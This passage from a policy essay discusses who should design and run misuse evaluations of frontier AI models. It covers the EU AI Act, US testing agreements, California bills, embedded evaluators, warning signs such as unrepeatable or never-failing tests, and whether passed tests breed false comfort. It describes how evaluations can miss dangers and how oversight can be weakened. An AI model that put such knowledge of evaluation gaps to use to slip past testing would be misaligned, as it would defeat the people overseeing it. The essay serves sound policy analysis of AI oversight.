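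The paper doesn't explain how to choose a level from the three criteria, and describes the choice as complex. It would be reasonable to require a higher level as the possible harm to outsiders grows, and to require it sooner if the company also wrote the test. The levels are less useful for a risk that nobody understands, because an auditor with complete access could still test for the wrong thing.

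The proposal warrants some caution because several of the paper's many authors worked for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would gain from more auditing. One author, Robert Trager, also co-wrote Stein and colleagues' study, Thurnherr and colleagues' framework and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, so agreement among the four publications is weaker support than agreement among four unconnected groups would be. They do disagree on one important matter. Brundage and colleagues want a private industry of auditors, partly to avoid relying on governments' expertise, while Stein and colleagues want public bodies to do the most critical work themselves.

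### How laws and agreements divide the work

The European Union has the most developed division of labour. Article 55 of its AI Act requires companies to evaluate their general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model itself if the company's information is insufficient or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work, and it can demand access to the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

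Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. A company can skip this step only if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searches early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

All three criteria have some counterpart here. The idea of systemic risk reflects harm to outsiders, and Article 55 requires standardised protocols. Uncertainty is reflected in the scientists' warning, which brings in the public evaluator, and in the code's exception for models similar to known ones. The exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator concerns capability. It allows a company to comply with the code and still be the only one to test its model, which gives governments a reason to increase the supply of evaluators.

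The EU AI Office has legal power to obtain a model, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* uses it as an example of an institution that ran tests others had designed. UK AISI has designed many tests but cannot compel access. A joint evaluation is more attractive than either body working alone because it would combine the AI Office's legal power with UK AISI's experience in designing tests.

In the United States, the federal arrangements are mostly voluntary. By May 2026 the government had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June set up a framework for early government access to certain models, but expressly ruled out using it for compulsory licensing. In August officials were finalising a review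 that would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

Limiting the review to closed models is hard to justify by any of the three criteria. A mistake with an open model does more harm to outsiders, because a company can't recall published weights. The review may be limited this way because it is easier to arrange with a few companies that already control access tightly.

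Two Californian bills, as introduced in 2025, focused on private evaluators. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a company sued for injury or property damage could have used its model's certificate as a defence. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

The legal defence in SB 813 would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also weaken their other reasons to test. In the earlier example of a company with $5bn to lose, a better test saved $40m in expected losses. If certification halved the company's chance of losing in court, the same test would save only $20m. The defence therefore makes sense only if the certifier's tests are good enough to replace the testing that the company no longer has a reason to buy.

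Voluntary promises made in September 2026 go further on access than on test design. The Associated Press reported that the heads of leading American technology companies had signed a non-binding White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In the same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could see how staff build, run and interpret a test, which other outsiders rarely can. But they would rely on the company for daily access and might come to share its assumptions. Their independence will depend on who pays them, who can remove them and whether they can publish without permission.

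| Rule or agreement | Who tests or audits | Criterion reflected |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The AI company | Externality; standardisation |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission | Externality; uncertainty |
| EU code of practice | The company and independent evaluators | Uncertainty |
| US executive order | Federal agencies, if companies agree | Externality, in national security |
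| American AI Security Act (bill) | The National Security Agency | Externality, in national security |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Private certifiers designated by the state | None directly |
| California AB 1405 (as introduced) | Registered private auditors | None directly |
| White House accord | External auditors | None directly |
| Embedded evaluators | Third parties inside the company | None directly |

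Most of these arrangements set out who runs a test or judges a company, but include little about who should develop the test. In practice, that leaves much of the design to whoever already has the model, usually the AI company. A government that wants someone else to develop the test will have to specify this in a contract, a grant or a rule about evaluations.

### Signs of a wrong choice

The clearest warning is a result that nobody can repeat, so a funder should have another team rerun part of the work within the first year, on the same version of the model. If the scores differ by more than the agreed margin, the records may be incomplete or the method may depend on a few people's skill. Better documentation can fix incomplete records. If the method depends on a few people's skill, the standardisation grade was too high, and the evaluation may need closer supervision or a different developer.

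Tests that never find anything are also suspicious, though a funder has to allow for chance. In the earlier example of 100 models, ten of them dangerous, a single evaluator raised 16 alarms, including false ones. That evaluator would have about a 17% chance of passing ten models in a row and a 3% chance of passing 20. Twenty clean results would therefore suggest either that the models are safer than people thought or that the test can't detect the danger.

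The funder can distinguish these explanations by including a model that ought to fail, such as one whose safeguards an independent team has already defeated, without telling the evaluator which it is. If misses are independent, a test that catches 70% of dangerous models has a 2.7% chance of missing three in a row, so three misses would be strong evidence against the test. They wouldn't show whether the developer was lenient or unskilled, but either would be a reason to stop relying on the test.

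If a company decides to release a model before the evaluation results arrive, the problem is different. The test may be excellent, but the evaluator got the model too late, had too few staff or lacked the authority to make the company wait. Replacing the test's developer would not fix the lack of authority.

An official should record when the company received an evaluation's findings, when it decided to release the model, and what it changed in between. In a case from December 2026, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and published its findings about two weeks after the public release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI may have seen the results privately before it decided to release the model, and it said that the released version had stricter safeguards. But the public can't tell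 from the publication date whether the test influenced the decision or the safeguards.

### When to reopen the assignment

The official should reconsider the choice of developer if, for example, a model solves a test early, as happened with the same test. UK AISI had planned to use it for several months, but the model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, with about $50 worth of tokens. A developer who was right for the old test may still be right for the next one, but the official should check, because a harder test can need different skills, more money and stronger containment.

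Other events also call for a fresh decision:

- The evaluator loses access to a model, or a government changes the terms on which it can share one.
- It gains a major client, funder or owner with a stake in the results.
- A company announces that it will publish the weights of a model that evaluators have treated as closed.
- Officials declassify information that had kept outside specialists away, or classify information that the evaluator needs.
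- An independent team replicates the test, or tries to and fails.
- A real attack follows a route that the test does not cover.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. The assignment of the work could follow the same rule. If it lapses only when someone decides to review it, the evaluator and the company may both prefer to leave it in place.

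Changing developers makes scores harder to compare, because a new team's score may differ from the old team's even if the model's abilities haven't changed. The two teams should therefore test at least one model in common. Otherwise, an official could mistake a more lenient method for an improvement in safety.

### Whether evaluation gives false comfort

Some critics think that misuse evaluations could do harm, however carefully officials assign the work. A passed test may make a company release a model sooner, a customer use it less carefully and a legislator see less need for regulation. The test covers only the dangers that somebody thought to measure, but people tend to forget this once a model has passed. Similarly, before 2008, investors bought securities that they might have examined more closely if credit rating agencies hadn't rated them highly.

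The example of the 100 models shows when false confidence would outweigh the benefit of testing. If the evaluator catches seven of the ten dangerous models and the companies hold those back, total harm falls by 70%, provided that people are as careful as before. Harm would rise above the original level only if false confidence made each of the remaining three models more than 3.3 times as harmful. But if the evaluator caught only three, a 43% increase in the harm from each of the remaining seven would cancel the benefit. False confidence is therefore most dangerous when a weak test has official backing.

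Defenders of evaluation can reply that people would not necessarily be more careful without it. They would have the companies' own assurances, which are harder to check. A public test can also lead to calls for more caution. After the GPT-6.2 Astra result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some business networks could now be at risk, told organisations that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and urged them to disconnect systems that didn't need the internet.

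This reply is persuasive for tests for dangerous abilities whose results are published. It is weaker for certificates, particularly if they also reduce a company's liability, as those under SB 813 would have done. A government can limit the damage by refusing to describe any model as safe and by publishing the test's known miss rate and assurance level with the result. It can also keep a company's other duties in force after a pass, so that those protections remain if the test missed something.
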